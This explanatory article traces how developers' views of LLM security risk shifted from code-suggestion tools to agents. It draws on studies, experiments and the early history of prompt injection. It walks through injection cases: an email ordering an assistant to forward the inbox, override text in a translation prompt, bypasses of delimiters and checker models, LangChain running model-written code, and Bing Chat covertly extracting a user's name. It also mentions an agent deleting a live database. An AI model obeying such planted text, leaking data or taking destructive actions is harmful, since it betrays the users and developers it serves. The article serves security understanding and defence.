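# How software developers' beliefs about LLM security risk changed after agents were deployed

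## What counts as a change in developers' beliefs about LLM security?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. Software developers began using LLMs in their daily work in 2021, when products appeared that suggest code as a person types. Since late 2024, many developers have also used agents, which edit files, run commands and act on online accounts with much less supervision. Others build LLMs into products such as support chatbots and email tools. The security risks of these uses include vulnerabilities in suggested code, leaks of private data, and text written by a stranger that redirects an agent that reads it.

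Developers' beliefs about these risks are harder to trace than the attacks, which usually leave a record. The evidence for beliefs is limited to forum posts, interviews and survey answers, and people often act against what they told an interviewer. The technical facts come first because most of the disagreements have been about them.

### One stream of text

An email assistant that can only summarise the newest message in an inbox combines three pieces of text: the developer's standing instruction, the user's request, and the message, which a third person wrote. The program joins them into a single text for the model to continue. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) thought this a surprising way to build software. Anyone could make a translation service with OpenAI's GPT-3 model by attaching a user's sentence to a line that began "Translate the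 following text".

Newer chat models take more structured input. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes four kinds of message: system messages from the developer, user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs such as a web page or an email. Special markers separate them. The OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-3.5 to give the developer's messages priority over the user's, and the user's priority over tool outputs. They compared an LLM application without such a ranking to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The training improved resistance to attempts to extract the system message by 63%, but it teaches the model to prefer some messages over others, which is weaker protection than a enforced boundary between them.

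In March 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) showed that a text's style can affect how a model internally represents its role more than the role marker does. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which marker surrounded the text. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in which every line, including the model's own earlier reasoning, sat inside user markers. The classifier assigned the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70%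 where it was highest.

A programmer can send a database a command and a value separately (a "parameterised query"), and the database will never run the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why developers cannot simply copy this fix for LLMs. An LLM doesn't handle data and instructions separately. It predicts the next token, a short chunk of text, from all the tokens so far.

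Even with labels that reliably marked which words came from an email, an assistant would still have to work out how far to act on them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) argues that no message is inherently data or inherently an instruction, because that depends on the task. In its example, a stranger emails to ask when a company's next model will come out, and the developer has told the assistant not to share project details with outsiders. The assistant only has to report the question if the user wants a summary, but if the user wants a reply, it has to treat the question as a request that conflicts with the developer's rule.

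### From summarising an email to sending one

Suppose the email contains an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, for the assistant to ignore its earlier ones. If the assistant follows it, that is prompt injection, a name Willison proposed in September 2022. This case is *indirect* prompt injection, because the hostile text was in content the assistant was reading. In *direct* prompt injection, the person using the application types it. An assistant that can only summarise will at worst produce a false summary, but that can still matter. David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool reading a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

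The same assistant can do more harm if it has a function for sending mail. In tool use, the model writes a function call as text, ordinary program code runs it, and the result is added to the model's input. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the assistant has functions to read, send and forward messages. The user asks for the latest email, which contains a friendly note about a meeting, followed by an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender. The assistant begins forwarding. Security specialists call this exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

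*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something in the outside world. It also rates agents on how trustworthy their inputs are and how sensitive the data they can access is. The email assistant's ratings on those two scales have not changed, because strangers could always write to the inbox and the inbox was always private. Only the range of actions it could take grew, so an attack that once produced a misleading summary could now cause a data breach.

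An agent takes the arrangement one step further. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this wording: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into six steps:

1. The developer's and user's prompts arrive.
2. The agent may fetch background documents.
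3. It may reason about a plan.
4. The model generates a tool call.
5. The surrounding software executes the call.
6. The result joins everything already in the context, and the loop returns to the second step.

Each pass can add text that the user has never seen, and a malicious sentence added early stays in the context while the model chooses later actions.

A jailbreak differs from prompt injection, although the two terms are often confused. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines it as inducing a model to ignore or get around its safety behaviour. If the owner of the inbox talks the assistant into writing a phishing email, the owner is carrying out a jailbreak, whereas in the forwarding attack the owner is the victim. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by rank, treating a jailbreak as user text overriding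 the system's rules and prompt injection as tool text overriding the user. However, Ye and colleagues also count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source.

Two common safeguards work from outside the model. One is the permission prompt, where the agent pauses until the user approves an action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe such requests as covering commands, file changes and access to outside resources. For the email assistant, the prompt might show the recipient and the text, with a button to send. The other is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. Neither safeguard requires the model to tell instructions from data, but both have gaps. A permission prompt protects only a user who reads it, and a sandbox must allow outgoing mail if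 the assistant's job includes sending it.

### Three periods

The history divides roughly by what the newest products could do.

The **code suggestion** period starts in June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot. It grew to include many more people a year later, when Copilot went on general sale. This kind of assistant only suggests lines of code, which a person accepts or rejects.

The period of **tool experiments** runs from late 2022 to 2024. Many people tried new LLM products and features during this time, but far fewer depended on them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, added plugins that connected it to outside services in March 2023, and gave programmers a standard way to let its models call functions in June 2023. In spring 2023, the open-source project AutoGPT ran a model in a loop with tools and very little supervision.

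Agent products date from late 2024. That October, Anthropic showed a demo in which, as Willison described it, a user lets its Claude model operate a desktop computer semi-autonomously. A month later it introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting LLM applications to tools and data. Its coding agent, Claude Code, followed in February 2025. OpenAI released a software kit for building agents in March 2025 and "ChatGPT agent", which can operate a browser, that July.

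These periods overlap, which makes statements from different years hard to compare. In 2021, "Copilot" meant a product that could only make suggestions. By 2026 it also had an agent mode, and 58.9% of the agent users surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) were using it. The meaning of "agent" varied even more. Before settling on a definition in September 2025, Willison had collected 211 definitions from readers and sorted them into 13 groups. Two developers who answered a question about agents in 2023 may have been thinking of quite different systems.

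### What each kind of evidence can show

Forum posts show what people bring up unprompted in front of a particular audience. In *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026) collected 14,253 comments about Copilot and narrowed them to 383 that raised security, privacy or trust concerns: 193 from Reddit, 170 from Hacker News and 20 from Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow is for concrete programming questions, while Hacker News users share links to papers and Reddit threads move into opinion and ethics, so the low count doesn't show that Stack Overflow's users worry less.

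The researchers also kept only Reddit comments containing "violate", "privacy", "insecure", "leak", "trust" or "security". This filter would have excluded any comment about prompt injection that used none of those words, so the study is poor evidence of how rarely the subject came up on Reddit. Counting uses of the phrase "prompt injection" would not be much more reliable because, as Willison (2024) complained, some people use it when they are talking about jailbreaking.

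Not everyone on Reddit is a developer. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported there, includes people who used a chatbot as a therapist or worried about what their doctor typed into one. Complaints can also increase without agents getting worse. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) covers complaints from January 2025 to June 2026, when adoption grew and users handed over larger tasks, and either change might explain a rise in some complaints.

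Interviews can show how and why a person's beliefs changed, which counts of forum posts cannot. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, two of whom described changing in opposite directions. One was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another grew more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. However, the participants were volunteers, many of them found through the researchers' professional contacts, and they were describing their own conduct from memory.

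Surveys reach more people than interviews but lose most of the detail. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, who mostly chose from fixed options, and they warn against comparing how common a view was among interviewees and survey respondents. Response quality is also a problem now that LLMs can fill in questionnaires. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 because the respondent finished implausibly fast, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. One rejected entry included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

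Who a study counts as a developer also matters. The participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers see risks in agentic products, include a software developer, a solution architect, a research scientist and a demand strategist in sales and marketing. Their views of an agent's risks may well depend on whether they build, run or sell it.

Vendor guidance records a company's position, so it can show when a warning appeared and how strong it was. But companies have commercial and legal reasons for their wording, and customers may not have read it. Security advisories are firmer evidence that a particular product had a particular weakness. They are public notices of flaws, often with a CVE number to identify the flaw and a CWE number to name its type. An advisory doesn't by itself show that anyone exploited the weakness, a distinction that news coverage can blur. *The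 Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events disclosed since 2022, separates harm from demonstrations. It lists the reported deletion of a live database by a Replit coding agent in July 2025 as real harm. It lists an emailed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers had shown a month earlier, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

### Whose belief, and did it change?

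A security belief includes a mental model of how the system behaves and how it fails. Two developers can give the same answer to a survey question about how much prompt injection worries them and still disagree about what it is. One may think of it as bad input, like a virus in an attachment, and look for a filter. Another may think that the text an LLM processes will always be able to alter its behavior, and so deny it access to anything valuable.

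Developers' behaviour needs separate evidence from their beliefs, because knowing about a danger evidently does not determine how someone acts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than the rest to often approve agent actions without close review. Official positions are also distinct from developers' beliefs. David C's statement that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated is the view of a specialist at a government agency, writing for security professionals. David C also reports that many people with web security experience misunderstand the problem. This is informed testimony about what others believe, but it comes from one person's conversations.

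The clearest evidence of a changed belief is a pair of dated statements from one person. Willison's post of September 2022 suggested that a fix for prompt injection might resemble a parameterised query, with instructions and data passed to the model separately. An update from April 2023, on the same page, calls that extremely difficult and perhaps impossible with current models. But a stated change of mind may not be a change in beliefs about risk. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how its writer's view changed after a discussion on X among several specialists, but that change concerned where to draw the line between the two terms.

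The share of agent users who hold a belief can also change because new users join, even if nobody changes their mind. Wu and colleagues cite a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up that put the figure at 59% in April 2026. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of the original users considered hidden instructions a serious threat and still did, but only 40% of the newcomers agreed, then of every 100 developers, about 19 of the 31 original users and 11 of the 28 newcomers would hold the view. The share among agent users would have fallen from 60% to just over 50%, which could be misreported as developers becoming less worried.

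To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, which they can seldom do with the forum data. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues removed usernames and timestamps from their final dataset to protect the commenters' privacy, so no one can use that dataset to check whether a person who distrusted Copilot in 2021 still did in 2025.

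## What worried developers when LLMs only suggested code?

While Copilot mostly suggested code, developers who discussed its security worried about the code it had learned from and the code it produced. From 14,253 forum comments, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues selected 383 posted between June 2021 and March 2025. They searched for 266 security terms, which left 3,360 comments, and then narrowed those by reading them and, on Reddit, by applying a shorter list of words. Clustering software sorted the 383 comments by meaning into 11 groups, which the researchers merged into four areas of concern.

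### Four complaints about Copilot

Copilot learned from public code on GitHub, and many commenters feared that it would repeat secrets or private code from its training data. One Reddit user asked whether it might save a company's confidential code and then suggest it to outsiders. Some also discussed data poisoning, in which someone deliberately publishes bad code so that a future model learns from it. A Hacker News user thought it could be "terribly fun" to upload proprietary code with fake licence files.

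Commenters also complained about insecure suggestions, which they again blamed on the training data. A Reddit user expected Copilot to suggest code "because it's common rather than good". Others noticed that it left out security features unless they asked for them, as *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional engineers, also describes. The complaint was well founded. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 programming requests to seven tools from around 2024, and all seven produced vulnerable code. The requests came from a set designed to invite security mistakes, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests produce vulnerable code.

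Licensing was more a legal worry than a security one. Even a permissive open-source licence such as MIT requires anyone who reuses the code to credit its author, and commenters pointed out that Copilot gave no credit. They couldn't find out where a suggestion came from, so they couldn't check whether they were allowed to use it.

The remaining complaint was about misplaced trust in the tools, often by other people. One Hacker News user predicted that inexperienced programmers would trust Copilot blindly while experts would get little use from it. A Reddit user described a workplace that had banned it because people who used it were "seemingly forever fixing bugs".

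It is unclear which worry was most common, because the paper names training-data exposure in one passage and insecure suggestions in another.

The platforms differed in emphasis. Hacker News supplied 44% of all the comments but 54% of those about insecure suggestions. Its users discussed the causes and suggested using Copilot only for repetitive, low-stakes work. Reddit supplied half of all the comments but about two-thirds of those on licensing and on misplaced trust. The shorter word list may partly explain the licensing figure, because it included "violate", which people often use about licences. Stack Overflow supplied only 5% of the comments but 14% of those about training data. One user there asked why Copilot had suggested a GitHub access token in a configuration file. Only 20 comments came from Stack Overflow, so one or two more could have changed that share noticeably, and the researchers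 did not test whether the differences between platforms were statistically significant.

Developers hardly mentioned prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues noted that it came up less often than data poisoning, but gave no count. Their abstract lists adversarial attacks such as prompt injection as one of four areas of concern, but their analysis replaces that area with misplaced trust and treats prompt injection as a minor topic under training data. They also describe prompt injection as deceiving Copilot with malicious instructions to get past its guardrails, which is closer to a jailbreak than to an attack by a third party. So perhaps none of these commenters was thinking about a third party's text redirecting the assistant.

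The Reddit word list makes that silence hard to interpret. The evidence from Hacker News and Stack Overflow is somewhat better, because the researchers used all 266 terms there and read every candidate. Even so, on Hacker News they found only scattered references to poisoned training data and adversarial prompts, among many more complaints about bad code.

### Why people used assistants they didn't trust

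Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). A central question was what worried people did next, which forum comments rarely explain. The professionals had worked in the industry for an average of 14.6 years, and eight were security experts. All 27 had used ChatGPT and 13 had used Copilot. OpenAI had begun connecting its models to tools by then, but the interviewees mostly described asking for code or advice and deciding what to do with the answer.

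Mistrust came up in 22 of the 27 interviews and security problems with the technology in 24. About half of the participants expected assistants to generate code with security flaws. Some worried that an attacker might have poisoned the training data, and a few admitted they would not be able to tell. In nine interviews, participants feared that other developers would accept output they didn't understand.

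At work, however, the main constraint was privacy. Participants feared that an AI company would suffer a breach, or would train on their code and reproduce it for someone else. Many therefore took code from assistants but never pasted in their own. One participant described breaking a problem down and asking about it as if speaking to someone outside the company. Employers that had AI policies also focused mostly on protecting company data, and seldom on whether the generated code was secure.

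People used the assistants anyway because they saved time, which came up in 22 interviews. Some wanted to stay competitive or learn new skills, and about half were curious. In six interviews, participants valued the assistant as a kind of security expert that might catch problems they would miss. About half had started using assistants instead of search engines and Stack Overflow, whose answers they had never fully trusted either.

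They also believed that they could catch the mistakes. Klemmer and colleagues describe three steps that participants commonly took:

1. They read the code and looked for anything odd.
2. They ran it and fixed what didn't work.
3. They put it through peer review and software tests, often the same ones that their colleagues' code had to pass.

Almost everyone described the first step, but most were looking for code that didn't work. Checking specifically for security came up in only five interviews, and one participant said they didn't do it. Another said that the small functions they generated "don't have security concerns at all". Participants tended to judge security by whether the code was correct, which is a poor guide because a login page can work even if it stores passwords in plain text. One participant described an assistant that didn't hash passwords (scramble them irreversibly before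 storing them) unless told to.

Few participants had run into actual security problems. Klemmer and colleagues compared this with experiments in which assistants led to less secure code, and concluded that professionals overestimate how well they check the code. They may be right, but their interviewees were mostly experienced professionals, while the best-known of those experiments used mostly students.

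The team also analysed 68 Reddit posts and 122 comments about using AI to write code. These rarely mentioned security by name, and only two posts dealt with it specifically. Commenters were most interested in whether AI would replace developers, although 24 comments warned that generated code was often poor and that people shouldn't rely on it. Security was much more prominent in the interviews, but the researchers had recruited people who dealt with security at least sometimes and asked them about it.

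### Could people catch the mistakes?

In the best-known experiment on this question, now mainly of historical interest, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people short security-related programming tasks (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. About 85% of the participants were students, and the rest were professionals.

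On four of the five tasks in the analysis, the people with the assistant gave fewer secure answers:

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message cryptographically | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results were mixed on the fifth task, writing a number-formatting function in C. On the database task, 36% of the people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code that was open to SQL injection, where text from a user can run as a database command.

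However, the groups were small. Three people (21%) signed a message securely without help, and one person (3%) did so with the assistant. Several simple comparisons between the groups were statistically significant, but the assistant had no significant effect on any single task once the researchers controlled for security training, student status and years of programming, and corrected for running several tests. Across all five tasks, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this assistant made these people's code less secure, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

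Yet on every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Those who trusted the assistant less tended to give more secure answers. On the folder task, participants who gave secure answers rated their trust in it at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 among those whose answers were insecure. This doesn't prove that mistrust improved the code, since people who know more about security may both write safer code and trust the assistant less. One participant submitted insecure message-signing code from the assistant after it passed the participant's own tests, which checked only that it worked.

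*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 159 developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini chatbot, and a third used the paid version. Each developer was told to pay attention to security while adding accounts, logins and a list of links to a small web application. The researchers gave one point for avoiding each of five common weaknesses and compared the 138 submissions that worked.

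The average scores out of 5 were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences favoured Gemini but were not statistically significant. Insecure password storage was less common with Gemini, at 17% and 20% in the two AI groups compared with 40% in the group without AI. But more than nine in ten submissions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, where another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. Very few participants mentioned that weakness.

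More experienced programmers did better on the security checks. The paper gives two figures for the increase in the odds of passing each check per standard deviation of experience, 23% and 43%. However, people who reported experience with security scored slightly lower on average than those who reported none.

In both experiments, participants overestimated the security of their code, and many submitted insecure work with or without AI. The results differ on whether the assistant was responsible. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. In the Gemini experiment, security was no worse with AI, and the self-ratings were almost the same, at 5.23 out of 7 without AI and 5.41 and 5.48 with it. The group without AI considered its code fairly secure but avoided fewer than two of the five weaknesses on average, which suggests that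 developers can be overconfident about security without using an LLM.

The difference could be because Gemini was a newer model than Codex, or because freelancers work differently from students. The choice of task probably matters too. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which 58 students wrote C code with a Codex model. Help from the model increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. The one task on which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm was also in C.

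Mousavi and colleagues tested 44 professional developers. Each completed two tasks, such as setting up an encrypted connection to a server, one with Copilot and one without. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but did not significantly improve its security. All of them knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot, and many failed to notice that their finished code was insecure. These results support Klemmer and colleagues' suspicion about professionals more directly than an experiment on students can.

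### The unreliable author

The forum users and interviewees largely saw the LLM as an unreliable author. They worried about the code it learned from or the code it produced, and they saw human review before use as the safeguard. The experimenters also focused on code, and all three teams measured the security of what people handed in.

Relying on existing checks was sensible when LLMs only suggested code. An insecure login function does no harm until it becomes part of a product, and before that someone has to accept it and usually someone else has to approve it. Software companies already had code reviews and automated tests to catch human mistakes, so they could apply the same checks to an LLM's code. One interviewee in Klemmer and colleagues' study said that AI-generated code "goes to the exact same review process" as everything else. In 25 of the 27 interviews, participants held the person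 using the assistant responsible for a vulnerability in its code, which is natural if no code enters the product without a person's agreement.

The experiments suggest that reviewers were worse at reviewing code than they thought. Better reviewers or tests would reduce this problem, so it still fits developers' model of the risk. That model left out other risks that more careful code review would not address.

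Data poisoning and prompt injection both let a stranger's text change what an LLM produces. Data poisoning works through training, so the attacker has to publish the bad code beforehand and hope that a future model learns from it. Prompt injection uses text that the model reads while it works, so it can take effect immediately, even if the training data was clean. A developer who worried only about training data might reasonably have concluded that a well-trained model could read any file safely.

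The model also did not account for harm that happens before the review. Suppose an agent reads a malicious instruction in a code repository, sends a password file to a stranger, and then finishes the feature its user asked for. A reviewer could read every line of the new code and find nothing wrong, because the agent did the damage through a command it ran while working.

Developers worried about leaks, but usually ones they would cause themselves by pasting something confidential into a chatbot. Their rule of never sharing company code made sense while they chose everything the LLM saw. A coding agent has to open the company's files to do its job, so developers who use one can't follow that rule.

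## How did developers understand prompt injection when LLMs first got tools?

Prompt injection became a public topic in September 2022, when most products built on LLMs only returned text. Over the next two years, developers connected models to web search, email accounts and programs that run code. Many kept ideas about the attack that had been reasonable for a chatbot.

### A boast in place of a translation

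The data scientist Riley Goodside started the debate by posting an example of a GPT-3 prompt. It began with an instruction to translate the text below it from English into French, but that text was an order to ignore the instruction and print a short boast. GPT-3 printed the boast. Willison wrote about the example on 12 September, named the attack prompt injection, and argued that it was a security exploit because companies were already selling software that worked this way.

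Other people had noticed the problem earlier. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes the company's private report to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack", and Willison has since credited that user with coining the term.

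On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. People quickly found that they could give it orders in their tweets. They got it to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer, threaten to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work, and reveal its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the attack took no programming knowledge and was easy to copy.

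A day later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison described going from amusement to "genuine concern". Willison knew how to stop other common web attacks but had no reliable way to stop prompt injection, and no number of automated tests could show that a defence would stop an attack nobody had thought of.

Hackaday, a site for technology hobbyists, compared the attack to SQL injection but added that "so far prompt injection is much funnier". In comments that month, several of its readers joked about film robots, but one argued that the attack was much less dangerous than SQL injection because it affected only the current user's session, while SQL injection can damage a whole database. Another agreed that the attack would matter only if a developer had made other mistakes as well.

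In *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022), the security specialist Bruce Schneier called prompt injection an attack "I had not previously considered." One of his readers thought it was just an AI version of the Word macro, a small program hidden in a document. Another objected that users can at least switch macros off, whereas GPT-3 could not distinguish the macro from the rest of Word. A third, Clive Robinson, wrote that engineers had known about this type of problem since the late 1960s and had never solved it reliably. When instructions and data share a channel, an attacker can pass one off as the other unless something marks the boundary with complete reliability. David C made much the same point three years later.

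A blogger who linked to Willison's posts compared prompt injection to social engineering, such as talking a call centre worker into revealing a customer's address.

The most pessimistic view appeared almost immediately, but these comments can't show how many developers shared it. Most of the commenters were anonymous, and few mentioned building anything with GPT-3.

### The comparison with SQL injection

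The name "prompt injection" invites a comparison with SQL injection, which is accurate about the cause but misleading about the cure. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. The simplest program pastes whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a database command. A visitor named O'Hara produces this:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Hara'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read "Hara" as part of the command, so O'Hara gets an error message. An attacker would type a working command after the apostrophe, perhaps one that deletes the customer list, and the database would run it.

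A parameterised query prevents this by sending the two parts separately:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go: `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`
2. The database works out what the command does, including which table it will search and what it will compare.
3. The program sends the name, and the database looks for customers whose names match it exactly.

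By the third step, the database has already parsed the command, so it will only search for the name, even if the name contains apostrophes or entire commands.

A program that pastes a customer's text under the words "Translate the following" makes the same mistake as the shop's first version, but GPT-3 has no equivalent of the second step. Nothing fixes the developer's instructions before the model processes the customer's text, so an instruction in that text can change the output just as the developer's can. Quotation marks around the text only add tokens, which the model may or may not treat as a boundary.

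The programmer @glyph, whom Willison quoted, gave another reason why the fix for SQL injection would not work for prompt injection. SQL injection comes from a mistake in syntax, and correcting it removes the problem. A prompt in ordinary language has no formal syntax, so there is no such mistake to correct.

Willison became less hopeful about separate inputs within days. On 16 September, he wanted formal research to show that a clean separation would work. The next day, in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, he suspected that it would be very hard, because AI companies surely knew about the problem and would have fixed it already if the fix were easy.

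A reader told Willison that one GPT-3 model already took an "instruction" and an "input" as separate fields, but commands in the input could still override the instruction. Later products looked even more like parameterised queries. Willison's running notes on prompt injection describe how Anthropic added system prompts to Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and promised that the model would follow them more closely than later text. The system prompt was just the text before a marker that opens the user's turn. OpenAI gave developers separate fields, then joined their contents into one stream of tokens. A web developer who saw those fields could easily have assumed that they kept instructions and data apart as reliably as a parameterised database query does.

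### Better wording, quotation marks and a second model

Developers who first tried to stop the attack treated it as a problem with the prompt's wording. Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and told GPT-3 to translate it anyway, but GPT-3 still printed the boast. He kept adding clauses, and Hackaday compared the resulting prompt to the small print in a contract. The longer versions sometimes worked, but none did so reliably.

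Another idea was to put the untrusted text inside delimiters, symbols that mark where a passage begins and ends. Goodside suggested a fixed format with the English text in quotation marks, and GPT-3 then translated the hostile sentence correctly. Willison reported that the programmer Brian Mastenbrook soon got around this with a text that imitated the end of one translation and the start of another task. The idea outlasted that format, and in May 2023 Willison was still arguing against it in a post called "Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection".

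Some people suggested using a second model to check the text for attacks. Marco Buono showed that this check could be defeated by a message addressed to both models. It told the first to ignore its task and the second to report that nothing was wrong, and the second did. One of Schneier's readers thought a detector might be easier to train if it could answer only yes or no. That would limit what an attacker could make the detector output, but the detector would still have to read the attacker's text.

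Willison also objected that filters block innocent text. A translation service that rejected anything resembling prompt injection could not translate an article about prompt injection. Similarly, web forums in the 2000s that removed anything resembling HTML to stop a different attack became useless for discussing HTML.

The more important objection was that stopping 99% of attacks is not enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Researchers' later tests of much stronger defences mostly supported the objection.

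A prompt that resisted every known attack on one model version might fail on the next, so a developer would also have to repeat the testing with each upgrade.

Developers changed their minds fairly quickly about whether to keep prompts secret. At first, Willison worried that attackers would steal a startup's prompt, which might be its most valuable asset. Users then extracted the instructions behind several products, including the AI features in the note-taking app Notion and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. After the Notion case in December 2022, the developer known as swyx wrote a post, which Willison linked to, comparing prompts to the JavaScript that a website sends to every visitor's browser. Anyone can read that code, so sensible developers don't put secrets in it. When GitHub Copilot Chat's instructions leaked in May 2023, including a rule against leaking them, Willison recommended that developers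 stop trying to hide prompts.

### Running whatever the model wrote

LangChain is an open-source library, first released in late 2022, that helps programmers link prompts together and let a model choose actions. One of its components answered arithmetic questions. Models were poor at arithmetic but good at writing short programs, so the component worked like this:

1. It sent the user's question to a model and asked for Python code that would calculate the answer.
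2. It ran that code with Python's `exec` function, which will run any Python code.
3. It gave the user the result.

LangChain's math component ran code written by the model without checking that it only did arithmetic. A user could therefore persuade the model to write code that read private files on the server, and the component would run it. In April 2023 this flaw received the identifier CVE-2023-29374, which covers LangChain up to version 0.0.131.

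A careful programmer would never run code typed in by a stranger. The component ran code that a stranger's question had shaped, because the code came from the model, which the component treated as a trusted part of the application.

Others had made similar mistakes. In February 2023, Willison quoted Ludwig Stumpp, who had used prompt injection to read the secret OpenAI key of a well-known GPT-3 application. Stumpp explained that a malicious user can run almost any code if a program directly executes GPT-3's output. Willison had warned in September 2022 that anyone passing a model's response to a programming language interpreter should think twice.

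The LangChain flaw also undermines the Hackaday reader's argument that prompt injection affects only the person who carries it out. The attacker was the user, but the code ran on the developer's server. Unlike prompt injection in general, the flaw had a conventional fix. A developer can refuse to run the model's code, or run it in a sandbox, without making the model resist every attack. LangChain later replaced `exec` in this component with a library meant for numerical expressions.

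By spring 2023, the main appeal of ChatGPT plugins and AutoGPT was that they could act on a model's output. The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* quotes Willison's view that tools like these turned prompt injection from a curiosity into "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". AutoGPT and its imitators had become popular within weeks. VentureBeat's *How prompt injection can hijack autonomous AI agents like Auto-GPT* reported that security specialists were only beginning to come to terms with the risks. Some people ran AutoGPT in an isolated container, which limited the files it could reach but didn't stop text on a web page from giving it a new task.

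### Instructions from a stranger

Early descriptions of prompt injection mostly assumed the attacker was the user. In September 2022, Willison described the attack as "a user injecting malicious input". *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), one of the first papers on the subject, studied how malicious users could make GPT-3 abandon its task or reveal its instructions. This assumption made the risk seem manageable, since a user who subverts a private chat usually gets only a strange answer.

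In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues questioned the assumption that the user writes the prompt. They named attacks in which someone else writes it indirect prompt injection. The first version of their paper, from February 2023, described attacks only on applications they had built themselves, according to its abstract in Schneier's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). They later added tests of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot.

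The researchers' own test application was a chatbot that could search the web, open pages, read and send emails, look up addresses and save notes. They ran it on GPT-3 and GPT-4 models. The tools returned material that the researchers had prepared, so nothing reached a real inbox or website. In one test, an email made the assistant forward that same email to the people in the user's address book, where other assistants might read it and forward it again. In another, the assistant saved part of an attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read those notes, when the attack took effect again.

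The researchers tested Bing Chat through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that could read the page a person had open. They hid instructions in pages stored on their own computer, so they could test the real product without putting an attack online. In one session, a researcher played a journalist and asked about the weather. The hidden instructions were to find out the user's name without arousing suspicion, but they didn't specify how. The chatbot asked about the journalist's plans and work, and after learning the name, it offered a link that contained it. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

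Bing Chat would end a conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a web page because Microsoft's filter checked only what the user typed.

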